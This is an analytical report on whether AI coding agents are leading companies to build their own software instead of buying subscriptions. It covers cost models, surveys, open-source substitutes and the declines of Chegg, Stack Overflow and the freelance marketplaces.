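Investors who sold software shares in 2026 were guessing whether customers would renew their subscriptions, cancel them, or have an AI agent write the program instead. By the autumn, researchers, consulting firms and software companies had tried to find out how many customers were building their own software. People have written many substitutes for commercial software, and about a third of respondents in one large survey said their organisation had skipped a purchase because it could build the product itself. But packaged software took a larger share of US software investment in 2025 than in 2022.

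### When building is cheaper than buying

Malo and colleagues compare the two options for one customer and one task at a time, because a program can be essential to one company and easy for another to replace. Over T months, the cost of buying is:

buying = (p₁ + … + p_T) + I + A + S

Here p is each month's price, I is the cost of connecting the product to the customer's other systems, A is the cost of administering it, and S is the cost of being locked in to the vendor. Building has more parts:

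building = B + V + M + (h₁ + m₁) + … + (h_T + m_T) + λF

B is the cost of writing the program, V of checking it, and M of moving over from the old one. Each month the customer pays h for hosting (and for any AI model the program uses while it runs) and m for maintenance. λF is the expected cost of failures, so a one-in-ten chance of a $40,000 mistake counts as $4,000. A customer should build if:

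building + Δ < buying

Δ stands for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust, and it can favour either option. Malo and colleagues did not estimate any of these costs. They offer the equations as a list of what a proper test would have to measure.

Suppose a company rents a booking tool for 50 people at $30 a month each, and its staff use only a few of the functions. The table compares the cost of renting the tool for three years with the cost of a replacement the company builds itself. For simplicity, it leaves out integration, administration, lock-in and migration.

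| Three-year cost | Buying | Building |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seats at $30 a month | $54,000 | |
| Writing the tool | | $4,000 |
| Checking it | | $6,000 |
| Running and maintaining it, at $900 a month | | $32,400 |
| Expected failures | | $4,000 |
| Total | $54,000 | $46,400 |

Building saves $7,600, but that margin could easily disappear. If upkeep costs $1,200 a month, building comes to $57,200 and buying is cheaper. Buying is also cheaper for a company with 42 users or fewer, because the subscription costs less with fewer users and most of the building costs stay the same. A company that would pay more than $7,600 to have a vendor to call when something breaks is better off renting.

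Writing the program now accounts for less than a tenth of the cost of building it. If a team of developers would once have charged $60,000 for the job, building would have cost $102,400 and nobody would have considered it. Agents have removed most of that expense, and even free code would save only another $4,000. Klotz cites an old rule of thumb that 60 to 80 per cent of a program's lifetime cost comes after the first version, and in the example upkeep is 70 per cent. The choice between buying and building therefore depends mostly on whether agents also make checking and maintenance cheaper, and there is much less evidence about that.

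The vendor can also respond by cutting its price. At $25 a seat, the subscription costs $45,000 and the customer has no reason to leave. The vendor loses a sixth of the revenue, and a count of cancellations would not include that loss.

### Seven considerations and four kinds of program

Price is only one of seven factors that Klotz took from research on outsourcing. For each one, Klotz asked what AI does for companies that build software and for companies that buy it.

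| Factor | If the company builds | If the company buys | Overall effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime cost | Writing gets much cheaper and upkeep somewhat cheaper, but model fees and extra checking add costs | Vendors save too, but will probably spend the savings on new features | Favours building simple programs; changes little for core systems |
| Competitive advantage | More custom programs are worth writing | Vendors offer deeper customisation | Favours building where a company's own data or methods matter |
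| Unusual requirements | Cheap to meet, if staff can state them clearly | A program shared by many customers can't fit every process | Favours building |
| Dependence on a supplier | The company owns its code but relies on a model provider | New AI features make the vendor harder to leave | Moderately favours building |
| Speed | Simple programs take days or weeks | Mature products already have years of features and connections | Favours building new kinds of program |
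| Quality and compliance | The company must find the errors and bears the legal liability | Vendors already have certificates and audit records | Strongly favours buying in regulated work |
| In-house skills | Staff must be able to direct agents and check the results | The vendor does the technical work | Favours buying, for companies without those skills |

A company can't decide just by counting how many factors favour building. Klotz treats in-house skill as a threshold, so a company with nobody able to check an agent's work should buy, however strongly the other factors favour building. Regulation can be nearly as decisive. If a company's own payroll program underpays people, there is no vendor to share the blame, and the makers of coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code.

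Building software with AI agents also makes a company dependent on a model provider. Because the company owns its code, it can change model providers more easily than it could change software vendors, but the provider can see its requirements, source code and business rules. The company can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines, usually with worse results. Cheap custom software may not be an advantage for long, since competitors can build it too. Klotz expects the lasting advantage to come from being good at directing agents.

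These factors lead Klotz to divide business programs into four types.

| Type of program | Examples | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity utilities | Simple dashboards, internal tools, basic workflow automation | Build by default |
| Differentiating custom applications | Customer-facing features, automation of a company's own processes | Consider building first |
| Regulated standard applications | Health records, financial reporting, personnel systems in regulated industries | Buy from a certified vendor |
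| Mission-critical systems of record | Core banking, company-wide accounting and planning, supply chains | Buy, and build only add-ons |

SaaS vendors have the most to lose in simple utilities. Many custom applications never had a vendor, and Klotz expects cheaper coding to make some of them worth writing for the first time, which would add software without replacing any subscriptions. Companies are also more likely to replace single modules than whole platforms. A company might renew its CRM subscription but build the extra features it used to buy, so the vendor would lose revenue while still counting the company as a retained customer.

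The framework rests on reasoning, and Klotz says nobody has yet tested it on companies' actual decisions. A company that weighted the factors differently could get different advice. Klotz may also be too pessimistic about the quality of AI-written code. One of the main pieces of evidence is a 2024 study in which more than 62 per cent of AI-written programs had security weaknesses, and agents have improved greatly since then. Malo and colleagues report October 2026 results in which nine recent models scored between 86 and 92 per cent on Vibe Code Bench, where a model has up to five hours to build a web application from a short description. The checks covered whether the features worked but did not cover security or upkeep.

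### Substitutes for twelve products

Customers will leave software vendors on a large scale only if agents are capable enough, people use them to write more software, some of that software competes with paid products, customers adopt it, and companies then buy less from vendors. Malo and colleagues looked for public data on each of these steps.

The amount of new software has grown. On PyPI, the main public library of Python code, the number of new packages grew by 1 per cent a year between the launch of ChatGPT and the arrival of coding agents in February 2025. It has since grown by 23 per cent a year. On the equivalent library for the Rust language, growth rose from 19 to 123 per cent a year. The acceleration does not line up neatly with the arrival of coding agents, however. When the researchers let the timing vary, its best-fitting start ranged from August 2024 to August 2025, depending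 on the library. Malo and colleagues also cite work by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use.

To find out whether the new programs compete with paid ones, Malo and colleagues chose 12 commercial products before searching for alternatives, so that they would not pick only products with famous imitators. The products were Screen Studio and Loom (screen recording), Grammarly and QuillBot (writing), Adobe Acrobat and Smallpdf (PDF files), Photoshop and Canva (images and design), Notion and Trello (organising work), and Postman and Retool (tools for developers). They then searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, as well as curated lists and other sources.

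Malo and colleagues found 575 open-source projects that seemed to do the main job of one of the 12 products and had at least 20 stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users. Only 45 passed a stricter rule, which required at least 50 stars and a description that named the commercial product. The stricter rule misses projects described only by what they do. The looser one relies partly on keywords, so they call 575 an upper limit. Neither rule tests whether a program is good enough for a company to use.

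Two-thirds of the 575 projects existed before coding agents. The other 191 appeared in about 20 months and have had less time to collect stars, so the count probably understates how fast people are now producing alternatives. Nearly half of the newer projects contain instruction files for AI agents, compared with 11 per cent of the older ones.

The new projects targeted narrow tools, as Klotz would expect. All six alternatives to Screen Studio and four of the five to Smallpdf appeared after February 2025. It is unclear how many will last. In a smaller sample, the newer alternatives had a median of four contributors, compared with 167 for those that predate ChatGPT. Older projects have had years to recruit people, but a company that adopts a program with four contributors may well end up having to maintain it.

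### Twelve applications in twelve days

When Adobe stopped selling permanent licences in 2013, unhappy designers had no equivalent to switch to. In early October 2026, a developer used Reddit to promote free, open-source replacements for seven Adobe programs. The developer had built them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The project, which became known as the Craft suite, soon added versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint, AutoCAD and the audio program Pro Tools.

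Malo and colleagues counted 12 applications, 11,760 recorded changes and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development. At least 61 per cent of the changes listed an AI tool as co-author. Each application came with instructions for agents to work on their own and ask a human only about licensing, publishing, or passwords and other secrets. In addition, 876 people from outside the project proposed changes to the code, and 2,075 reported problems or made requests. GitHub recorded more than 4 million downloads, but the total includes automatic updates.

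The developer had predicted roughly complete parity with Adobe within a month, then told readers of the forum Hacker News that the suite was "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026). According to the project's plan, it was 45 per cent ready for real work and still needed 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agents' time. The makers' own ratings of all 12 applications ranged from 38 per cent for the AutoCAD substitute to 62 per cent for the Illustrator one, with a median of 50. ArtCraft's *Crafting Apps*, the makers' page offering the programs, labelled the first seven "early alpha" or "in development".

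People who tried the programs broadly agreed with those ratings. In *Software is over*, Downes (2026) found that the substitute for Lightroom, Adobe's photo editor, could not open the raw files from Downes's camera and offered to edit compressed copies instead. In *ArtCraft review*, Popular AI (2026) concluded that the suite could "not yet" replace Adobe for most professionals, though it could handle ordinary vector drawing and everyday PDF tasks. The programs might satisfy an occasional user, but they would not satisfy a photographer who works from raw files.

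If a hundred agents could divide the remaining work perfectly, they would finish even 4,100 hours of it in less than two days, so writing code is probably not the main cause of the delay. Someone has to discover that a particular camera's files won't open, or that a printer rejects a document, and such problems appear only when people use the programs for real work. In Malo and colleagues' equation, finding these problems falls under V, the cost of checking. A company that needs to open only one kind of camera file has much less to check than a project that wants to replace Photoshop for everyone.

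The suite shows how quickly a few people with agents and a crowd of volunteers can produce a rough substitute for a very large product. It is one case, famous for its speed, and nobody has shown that its users cancelled any subscriptions. Downes thought finishing the suite might take a year, which would still be very fast for software that Adobe developed over decades.

### Spending and installations

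The US Bureau of Economic Analysis divides companies' software investment into packaged programs, custom programs from outside suppliers, and programs that companies write for themselves. Malo and colleagues found no sign in its figures of a national move towards building software. Packaged programs rose from 46.3 per cent of the total in 2022 to 49.6 per cent in 2025, while programs that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent.

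These statistics are a poor way to detect AI-assisted building. The Bureau values in-house software by what companies pay their developers, so if ten developers use agents to write three times as much, the figure stays the same. If the company then dismisses two of them, the figure falls, even though the company is building more than before it adopted agents. The series also stops in 2025, before the agents that alarmed investors were on sale. It is good evidence that companies were still buying software at that point, but weak evidence of how much they were building.

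Installation counts show a similar pattern for a few products. On Homebrew, a free service that Mac users, many of them programmers, use to install software, Postman kept growing while a free rival took a large share of new users. Installations of Postman, a program for testing the connections between other programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Over the same period Bruno, an open-source alternative, went from almost nothing to 75,820, or 54 per cent of Postman's figure.

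Bruno's success is an exception among the alternatives Malo and colleagues tracked. AppFlowy, for example, reached only 2.4 per cent as many installations as its competitor Notion. Bruno predates ChatGPT, so its success may have nothing to do with AI. The figures are for installations rather than paid seats, so they can't show what Postman earned or would have earned without Bruno.

### What customers told the survey-takers

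In McKinsey's report *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026), 32 per cent of survey respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. The survey ran in May and June and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries.

The 32 per cent is a share of respondents whose organisations regularly use AI, because McKinsey put the question only to them. The industry groups in the results add up to about 1,330 of the 1,719 people surveyed. If nobody else had skipped a purchase, the share of the whole sample would be about a quarter.

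Technology companies came top at 41 per cent, healthcare came second at 39, and the public sector came last at 17. The healthcare group had only 47 respondents, so its true figure could be more than ten percentage points higher or lower. The result may not contradict Klotz's advice to buy regulated software from vendors, because the question also covered single features. A hospital that built a staff rota but kept its vendor for patient records would count as a yes and still be following that advice.

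In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, reported by Malo and colleagues, 13,338 developers who build software in-house described what it was for. The most common answers were small scripts (77.3 per cent) and internal tools for their team (63.0 per cent). Only 18.6 per cent, or about 2,500 people, said they were replacing a paid vendor. This fits the idea that most cheap new software does jobs that no vendor was doing.

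Other surveys produced more dramatic figures. EY (2026) commissioned a poll of 534 senior US executives and reported results for those whose organisations were investing in AI. Of these, 76 per cent said that off-the-shelf software no longer met their organisation's specific needs, and 87 per cent said their organisation was developing its own software with AI or running at least one pilot to do so. Seventy-two per cent reported problems that were slowing such work. The most common included security, regulatory compliance and programs that staff create without the IT department's knowledge.

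In Retool's *The build vs. buy shift*, 35 per cent of 817 people said they had already replaced at least one rented program with a custom one. In a press release, Retool (2026) attributed the result to "35% of enterprises", but the respondents were its own "customers and builders". Retool sells tools for building internal software, so the survey probably overstates how common such replacements are among enterprises.

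### What the consultants have to sell

McKinsey and EY have less direct interests than Retool, but both earn money by advising companies on AI. Dan Tinkoff and Lieven Van der Veken, who led the writing of McKinsey's report, are global leaders of QuantumBlack, the firm's AI arm. The report credits the most successful companies with redesigning how they work and committing their senior leaders to AI, the kind of change McKinsey's consultants help clients make. In EY's press release, 93 per cent of executives say organisations need proper governance before staff build their own software, and the head of EY's risk consulting business in the Americas recommends a "robust governance framework".

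Their interests don't prove that the numbers are wrong, and McKinsey also published some unflattering ones. Only 37 per cent of its respondents credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. In EY's survey, 98 per cent reported a positive return on their AI projects. Both could be true, because a project can pay for itself without affecting the profits of a large company. But when nearly everyone agrees with a flattering statement, we learn little about how companies differ, which should also lower confidence in EY's 87 per cent.

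Forecasts deserve even more caution. In EY's poll, 82 per cent of respondents expected per-seat pricing to matter less in their industry within five years. But executives have been poor at predicting even their own companies' spending on AI. A year earlier, 35 per cent had expected their organisation to be spending at least $10 million on AI by the time of this poll, and only 23 per cent were.

McKinsey's respondents made a similar mistake about staff numbers, which matter to vendors that charge per seat. In 2025, 32 per cent expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent said it had. Two-thirds reported little or no change. So vendors had probably lost only a modest number of seats to AI-related staff cuts by the summer of 2026, although 39 per cent of respondents expected cuts in the following year.

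### Why 32 and 18.6 per cent can both be right

McKinsey's survey asked whether an organisation had decided not to buy something, while Stack Overflow's asked individual developers what their own programs were for. A company can skip a purchase without replacing any vendor it already pays. It could also answer yes to McKinsey because of a single skipped purchase, even if most of its developers had nothing to do with it.

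Suppose 100 companies each have ten in-house developers, and at 32 of the companies, six developers have written software their employer would otherwise have bought. A survey of managers would find that 32 per cent of companies had skipped a purchase, while a survey of developers would find that 19 per cent (192 of 1,000) had built a substitute.

Suppose that each of the 100 companies spends $1 million a year on software and that each of the 32 avoided a contract worth $10,000. Vendors would lose $320,000 out of $100 million, or about 0.3 per cent, which is too little to notice in national statistics. If the contracts were worth $100,000 each, the loss would be 3.2 per cent, nearly a third of a year's growth in a market that would otherwise grow by 10 per cent. The surveys are consistent with either case, because neither McKinsey nor Stack Overflow asked how much money was involved.

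Each kind of evidence has other gaps too.

| Evidence | Measures vendors' lost income? | Covers private tools? | Detects later abandonment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's question | No | Yes, if the respondent knows of them | No |
| Stack Overflow's question | No | Yes | No |
| Public code projects | No | No | Partly, if work on a project stops |
| Homebrew installations | No | No | Partly, if installations fall |
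| National investment figures | No, only total spending | Only through developers' pay | No |

The most important gap may be the lack of data on companies that later abandoned the tools they built. A company that built a tool in April and returned to the vendor in December would still have answered yes in May. Malo and colleagues describe how a product team at Lucid, a software company, considered commercial tools for researching customer accounts and then built its own, called Archie. The team reported costs for using the AI model, work on code review and security, and uncertainty about who would maintain the tool. The account comes from Airfocus, a business Lucid owns, and describes a tool still in use, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such projects fail.

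Model costs could also send some companies back to vendors. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the companies reporting the largest gains from AI ran into cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as the others. Nearly half of these companies had also skipped a software purchase, against 31 per cent of the rest, so the companies that build the most software may be the first to run into these limits.

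To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow individual companies for several years, recording what each one cancelled, built and spent on upkeep, and whether it was still using the tool at the end. In the meantime, Malo and colleagues propose a simpler check of whether the share of in-house builders who are replacing vendors has risen above 18.6 per cent by 2028.

### Customers who neither buy nor build

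Malo and colleagues found no new open-source candidates to replace QuillBot, which rewrites sentences in different words, after February 2025. But a general assistant can already rewrite a paragraph, so customers can leave QuillBot without anyone writing a replacement. A subscriber who cancels for that reason publishes no code and installs nothing, and their employer would be correct to report to McKinsey that it had built no software.

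The sellers' own user and revenue figures are the best place to look for these customers. A few businesses, including Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, have lost users on a larger scale than any survey of software buyers has yet suggested.

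## Firms whose users left first: Chegg, Stack Overflow and the freelance marketplaces

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Chegg sold students subscriptions to homework help. Stack Overflow ran a free website where programmers answered each other's questions. Fiverr and Upwork matched freelancers with people who wanted a logo, a translation or a few days of programming. Although these were not typical software vendors, they have competed with general-purpose AI for four years, while investors only began to panic about Salesforce and ServiceNow in 2026. Their results therefore show what happened after customers left, whereas share prices and surveys mostly reflect expectations.

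### Chegg's missing students

Chegg rented out printed textbooks before it moved online. A student stuck on a chemistry problem could search for it on the web, find Chegg's site and pay a monthly fee to see a worked solution. Chegg had 5.0 million subscribers in the last quarter of 2022, 8 per cent more than a year earlier (Chegg, 2023).

In February 2023 Chegg forecast revenue of $745 million to $760 million for the year, while analysts had expected about $818 million. According to Stocktwits' *Cheggmate for Investors* (2023), Chegg blamed its recent weakness on lower college enrolment, a strong labour market and inflation, and said subscriber growth had already passed its low point. In May its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that ChatGPT was slowing new customer sign-ups, and the shares lost nearly half their value in a day. Revenue for 2023 came in below the forecast range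 and fell faster in the following years, according to the annual figures in edgar.tools' *CHEGG, INC*.

| Year | Chegg's revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $776 million | |
| 2022 | $767 million | −1% |
| 2023 | $716 million | −7% |
| 2024 | $618 million | −14% |
| 2025 | $377 million | −39% |

In the second quarter of 2025, Chegg had 2.6 million subscribers, 40 per cent fewer than a year before, and its subscription revenue was down 39 per cent, so the remaining students were paying about as much as before (Chegg, 2025). Chegg also said that it kept a high proportion of its subscribers. However, too few new students were replacing those who graduated. That autumn, Chegg (2025) explained that fewer people were visiting the site, which reduced both subscriptions and advertising income.

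AI hurt Chegg through two of the four routes. A general assistant could do the task, often for free. Google had also begun placing AI-written answers above its search results, so a student could read one without opening Chegg's page, and Chegg lost a sale each time. An agent could similarly hide a vendor's screens from office workers, but a CRM vendor would still store the customer's data.

### Chegg's four responses

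In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, Chegg announced an AI tutor called CheggMate, built with OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Chegg's *Form 10-K* (2026), the company had put AI into its main study product by 2026, using both its own models and rented ones. It supplied them with material from a library of more than 100 million pieces of learning content.

This means Chegg doesn't fit easily with the theory that incumbents fail because they delay a product that would cannibalise their sales. Envelopment fits better. Students who already had ChatGPT needed a reason to pay for another assistant, and for most of them, more reliable chemistry answers were apparently not enough. But nobody outside the company can say how good the tutor was, so a poor product remains a possible explanation.

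Chegg then sued Google in US federal court in February 2025, claiming that Google used publishers' material to write its AI summaries and that the summaries kept students away from Chegg's site. Damages might have helped Chegg's finances but would not have changed how students look for answers.

Chegg also cut costs. In May and October 2025 it announced layoffs of about 640 people, more than half its workforce, partly blaming students' use of generative AI. Research and development spending fell from $170 million in 2024 to $93 million in 2025. The cuts helped reduce its third-quarter loss from $17.5 million in 2025 to $4.7 million in 2026, and by then it had paid off its convertible debt.

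Costs did not fall as fast as revenue. After the direct costs of its services, Chegg kept 74 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2022 and 60 cents in 2025, and it expects to keep 46 to 48 cents in the last quarter of 2026. This is probably partly because a library of solutions costs about as much to run for two million subscribers as for five million, so Chegg saves little when a subscriber leaves.

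The fourth response was to change businesses. In February 2026 Chegg split into Chegg Skilling, which teaches languages and workplace skills and sells largely to employers, and a "legacy" homework arm that it would run for cash (Chegg, 2026). Rosensweig predicted double-digit growth for the skills arm in 2026. Its revenue grew 2 per cent in the second quarter (Chegg, 2026) and shrank 6 per cent in the third. Homework revenue halved from $60.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $30.0 million a year later (EconoTimes, *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million*, 2026). To replace the revenue lost in that year, the skills arm would have had to nearly triple in size.

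By November Rosensweig was describing Chegg as an "employability company" that would help people find internships and jobs. Its Internships.com service, introduced in September, had attracted more than 100,000 visitors, and three colleges were testing it. Chegg has not said that the service brings in much money.

Chegg's shares were worth about $25 at the end of 2022. They were at $1.39 just before the second-quarter results of 2025, according to *Chegg Q2 2025 slides reveal 36% revenue drop* (2025), and at $0.68 on 3 November 2026. FinancialContent's *Chegg’s (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026) valued the company at $74 million. Chegg held almost $44 million in cash and investments, so investors were paying about $31 million for everything else.

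Chegg has not closed or sold itself in distress. But its 2026 revenue is on course to be about $200 million, roughly a quarter of the 2022 figure, and its homework business is well on the way to being very small. Its managers are letting that business shrink while collecting what revenue it still brings in, as King and Baatartogtokh's expert said weaker firms tend to do. None of the four responses has restored the lost revenue.

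### Stack Overflow

Chegg was still gaining subscribers when ChatGPT arrived, so the timing suggests that AI caused its decline. AI's effect on Stack Overflow is harder to judge because the site's decline had started long before. Programmers posted a record 207,000 new questions in March 2014. The monthly average for 2022 was 112,934, already 36.7 per cent lower than in 2017, and in September 2026 there were 986, or about 33 a day, according to Malo and colleagues.

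By a rough calculation, the older trend accounts for less than a third of the fall since 2022. A fall of 36.7 per cent over five years is about 9 per cent a year, and at that rate programmers would still have been posting roughly 78,000 questions a month in 2026. The calculation is rough because a decline can speed up by itself. A site that keeps all its answers needs fewer new questions as the archive fills, and a newcomer who finds it quiet may ask elsewhere.

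Comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites is a better way to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Malo and colleagues report that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) did this and found that activity fell further on Stack Overflow than on the comparison forums after ChatGPT's release. The comparison accounts for anything that affected all the forums alike, such as a change in how many people were learning to program, but not for problems peculiar to Stack Overflow. If the other forums were also losing users to ChatGPT, the gap understates AI's effect on Stack Overflow.

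Here too, general assistants did the task. A programmer can paste an error message into a chatbot and get an answer at once, without bothering a volunteer. Coding agents then made many questions unnecessary, because they run the program, read the error and try to fix it themselves.

In December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. The answers looked plausible but were too often wrong, and there were too many for volunteers to check. The ban may have protected the quality of the archive, but it could not bring back people who had stopped visiting. In 2024 the company agreed to supply its data to Google and then to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

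Neither deal had a published price, so it is unclear how much of the site's lost business the data sales have replaced. The sales have not brought back the questions, which also makes the site's data less attractive to buyers. AI companies would most like to buy good answers about new tools, and the site now collects very few. Its archive still has some value, though it is becoming dated.

Stack Overflow also sells companies a private version of its site, where staff answer questions about their employer's own systems. A chatbot can't answer those questions from its training. This is the company's closest product to ordinary business software, and probably the hardest to replace with a general assistant.

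### Fiverr and Upwork

Fiverr and Upwork take a cut of what customers pay freelancers. Fiverr's latest results as of mid-October 2026 showed 21.9 per cent fewer active buyers than a year earlier and a 15.5 per cent fall in marketplace revenue. Its managers blamed AI for reducing both visits to the site and demand for the work that is easiest to automate. Fiverr cut about 250 jobs in September 2025 to reorganise around AI, but this did not stop the decline in buyers and revenue.

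Upwork did better. Malo and colleagues report that its active clients fell 4.1 per cent and the value of work fell 3.6 per cent, while a measure of its operating profit rose 12.3 per cent. Upwork (2026) reported revenue of $186 million on $914 million of work in the third quarter of 2026. The average client had spent $5,418 over the year, 8 per cent more than before, and the number of contracts worth at least $100,000 rose 7 per cent.

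Rising spending per client is less reassuring than it looks, because the average also rises when small clients leave. In a marketplace with 100 clients, half spending $200 a year and half $10,000, the average is $5,100. If ten of the small clients switch to an AI assistant, the average rises to about $5,640, although no one is spending more. Upwork says its existing clients are also doing more on the site, and the growth in large contracts supports that. Spending per buyer also rose at Fiverr while it lost more than a fifth of its buyers.

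Some of the lost work went to general assistants, which can write a product description or translate a letter. In programming, some customers may have taken the third route, using an agent to build what they would once have hired someone to build. The marketplaces' own figures don't show how much of the decline came from each of these and how much from a weak economy. Demirci and colleagues (2025), cited by Malo and colleagues, found that demand for freelance work that is easy to automate weakened relative to work that needs manual skills, a difference that a general slump in freelancing would not by itself explain.

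AI has also brought Upwork business. Clients spent $112 million in the third quarter on freelancers with AI skills, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, often for help using AI in their own companies. But this was only 12 per cent of total spending on the site, and a fall of less than 5 per cent in all other work would cancel the increase of about $40 million. In the second quarter, total spending fell even though AI-related work grew. AI work has partly offset the decline without restoring the old volume, and Upwork has protected its profits mainly by charging more effectively and cutting its own costs.

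Upwork has also stopped relying on people finding its website. In August it began letting AI agents search for freelancers and draft job posts, so a client can hire someone from inside Claude or ChatGPT. The value of work started this way more than doubled between September and October, though Upwork did not say from what level. If this catches on, Upwork will still collect its fee, but whether a client is offered a freelancer at all will depend on the assistant, which may offer to do the job itself.

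### What these firms lacked

Chegg and Stack Overflow both owned large collections of data, the same asset that many business-software vendors say will protect them. The collections didn't protect their owners because they answered questions that were the same for everybody. A model trained on enough text can explain how to balance a chemical equation or sort a list in Python. Training can't supply what a hospital paid a nurse in March, or what discount a salesperson promised a customer last week. Payroll and CRM vendors hold records of that kind, and an assistant has to get them from somewhere to answer questions about them.

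Customers could also leave these firms easily. Stack Overflow was free to read. Chegg told investors that its homework business depended on small purchases by students, who leave when they graduate. It had 8.2 million subscribers over the course of 2022, but only 5.0 million in the last quarter. By contrast, a company that rents Salesforce's software has signed a contract for a year or more, trained its staff on the software and connected it to its other systems.

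Two comparisons suggest that this difference matters. Chegg's skills arm, which sells partly to employers under contract, lost 6 per cent of its revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the homework arm lost half. Upwork has been shifting towards larger clients and more complex work, and it lost a far smaller share of its customers than Fiverr did. Both comparisons are imperfect, because learning Spanish is a different need from finishing homework, and the two marketplaces attract different kinds of work. All of these firms are also famous because they lost users, so their cases don't show how many similar businesses kept theirs.

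### Whether the protection lasts

Contracts and switching costs keep existing customers from leaving but do much less to bring in new ones. Chegg's decline came mainly from students who never signed up.

Suppose a homework site and a business-software vendor each have 100 customers. The site loses 60 per cent of its customers every year and wins 60 new ones. The vendor loses 8 per cent, about the rate at which Salesforce reports losing contract value, and wins 8 new customers. Then AI halves the number of new customers each wins, and nothing else changes.

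| Years after the change | Homework site's customers | Vendor's customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 96 |
| 3 | 53 | 89 |
| 5 | 51 | 83 |
| 10 | 50 | 72 |

Both are heading towards 50 per cent. In this example, loyal customers only give the vendor more time. That time is valuable because a vendor that still has 83 per cent of its customers after five years can pay for a new product, whereas Chegg's revenue had halved within three years of ChatGPT's release. But a slow decline is also easier to blame on other causes. Chegg attributed its first weak forecast to enrolment, jobs and inflation, and a vendor that has lost 4 per cent of its customers will find similar explanations.

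The vendor is in a better position if its advantages also help it win new customers. A hospital choosing its first personnel system still wants certificates, support and someone to hold responsible, and these complementary assets may persuade it to buy from a vendor even when an agent could write the program. AI would then take away far fewer than half of the new customers, and the vendor might settle near 90 rather than 50. Vendors of screen recorders or PDF tools have much less to offer beyond the program itself.

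Switching costs may also fall. Malo and colleagues assume that more capable agents make a program cheaper to write, and perhaps to check and maintain, but they hold the cost of switching from the old program constant. Much of that cost comes from tedious work that agents are getting better at, such as copying records into a new format and rebuilding connections to other programs. If agents can do this work reliably, the vendor in the example will lose more than 8 per cent of its customers a year, and its difficulty attracting new customers will become visible sooner. Retraining staff would still cost money, but less if they work through an assistant and rarely see the program's screens.

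Private records look like the more lasting protection, since customers need them even if they stop using the vendor's interface. But the records belong to the customer. A vendor can make them hard to extract and charge AI agents for access, but other firms could store them too. The protection depends partly on the vendor's terms for access and partly on how much customers trust anyone else to keep an accurate copy.

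Malo and colleagues say there is not yet evidence of how much data, connections to other systems and support protect vendors' prices or renewals. They propose checking by 2031 whether the most exposed vendors show more pressure on seats, prices and revenue than less exposed ones. By then, the vendor in the example would have lost only about a sixth of its customers but would be winning half as many new ones as before, so researchers who looked only at renewals would see no problem.

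## What executives say and what company filings say

Managers see cancelled seats and lost sales before anyone outside the firm does, so their statements could be the earliest evidence of trouble. But they also have to reassure customers, staff and shareholders. Chegg's assurance in February 2023 that the worst was over lasted only until May. Software executives made many confident statements in early 2026, mostly in interviews and on earnings calls, but the risk factors in their companies' filings were much gloomier.

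### Four arguments for the defence

The simplest argument executives make is that AI helps their firm. On 22 January 2026, ten days after Anthropic released Cowork, Carl Eschenbach, then chief executive of the personnel and finance software company Workday, told CNBC that AI was a tailwind and "absolutely not a headwind" (Slashdot's *Workday CEO Calls Narrative That AI is Killing Software 'Overblown'* (2026)). Workday's shares had already fallen 15 per cent since New Year. Dylan Field, chief executive of the design software company Figma, made the same argument on 18 February: "As AI gets better, Figma gets better" (Figma's *Prepared Remarks* (2026)). Field reasoned that good design matters more when anyone can produce software. That may be right, but it requires AI to attract more users to Figma than it replaces.

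Eschenbach left 18 days after the interview. Workday (2026) announced that its co-founder Aneel Bhusri was returning to lead the company in the "rapidly evolving AI era". It reaffirmed its financial forecast in the same statement, so the departure is weak evidence that Eschenbach was wrong about the business.

A second argument is that newcomers can't copy the firm's data or its customers' trust. Eschenbach also made this argument, telling CNBC that being an incumbent had let Workday build trust and gain access to customers' data (Gray (2026), in *DAVOS*). On 24 February Bhusri described Workday's business as one "where trust and accuracy matter most" (Workday (2026)). The argument is close to Teece's point about complementary assets, and it is more convincing for payroll records than it was for Chegg's chemistry answers. But customers who trust Workday may still employ fewer people.

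Yamini Rangan, chief executive of HubSpot, which sells CRM software, was more specific in February. An analyst asked what HubSpot would do about clients whose agents pull their data out for use with other companies' AI. She replied that "we are not a free data pipeline" and that HubSpot would measure this access and charge for it, according to The Information. Anyone can later check whether HubSpot did so and whether customers paid.

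Some executives have dismissed the panic. In early February, during the sell-off, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called the idea that AI would replace software tools "the most illogical thing in the world" (Daily Sabah's *Nvidia's Huang shrugs off fears AI could replace software tools*). He argued that AI would use existing tools instead of rebuilding them. Field similarly told analysts that people would keep using software "and increasingly agents will, too" (Fortune, 2026).

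Huang and Field may be right that customers will still need the software, but they don't address the threat to revenue. When a retailer's AI agent takes over half of its support queries, the help-desk program may process as many queries as before while the vendor sells fewer seats.

The boldest argument is that the incumbent will do the disrupting. The main example is Satya Nadella's prediction in December 2024 that agents would take over the logic of business applications. Fisher reported that Nadella was asked whether Microsoft's emphasis on Copilot, its AI assistant, would make some existing infrastructure obsolete. He answered that business applications would "probably" all "collapse" in the era of agents. In the transcript published by Windows Central, he also predicted that agents would update several databases without favouring any vendor's, and that customers would then begin to replace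 the databases too.

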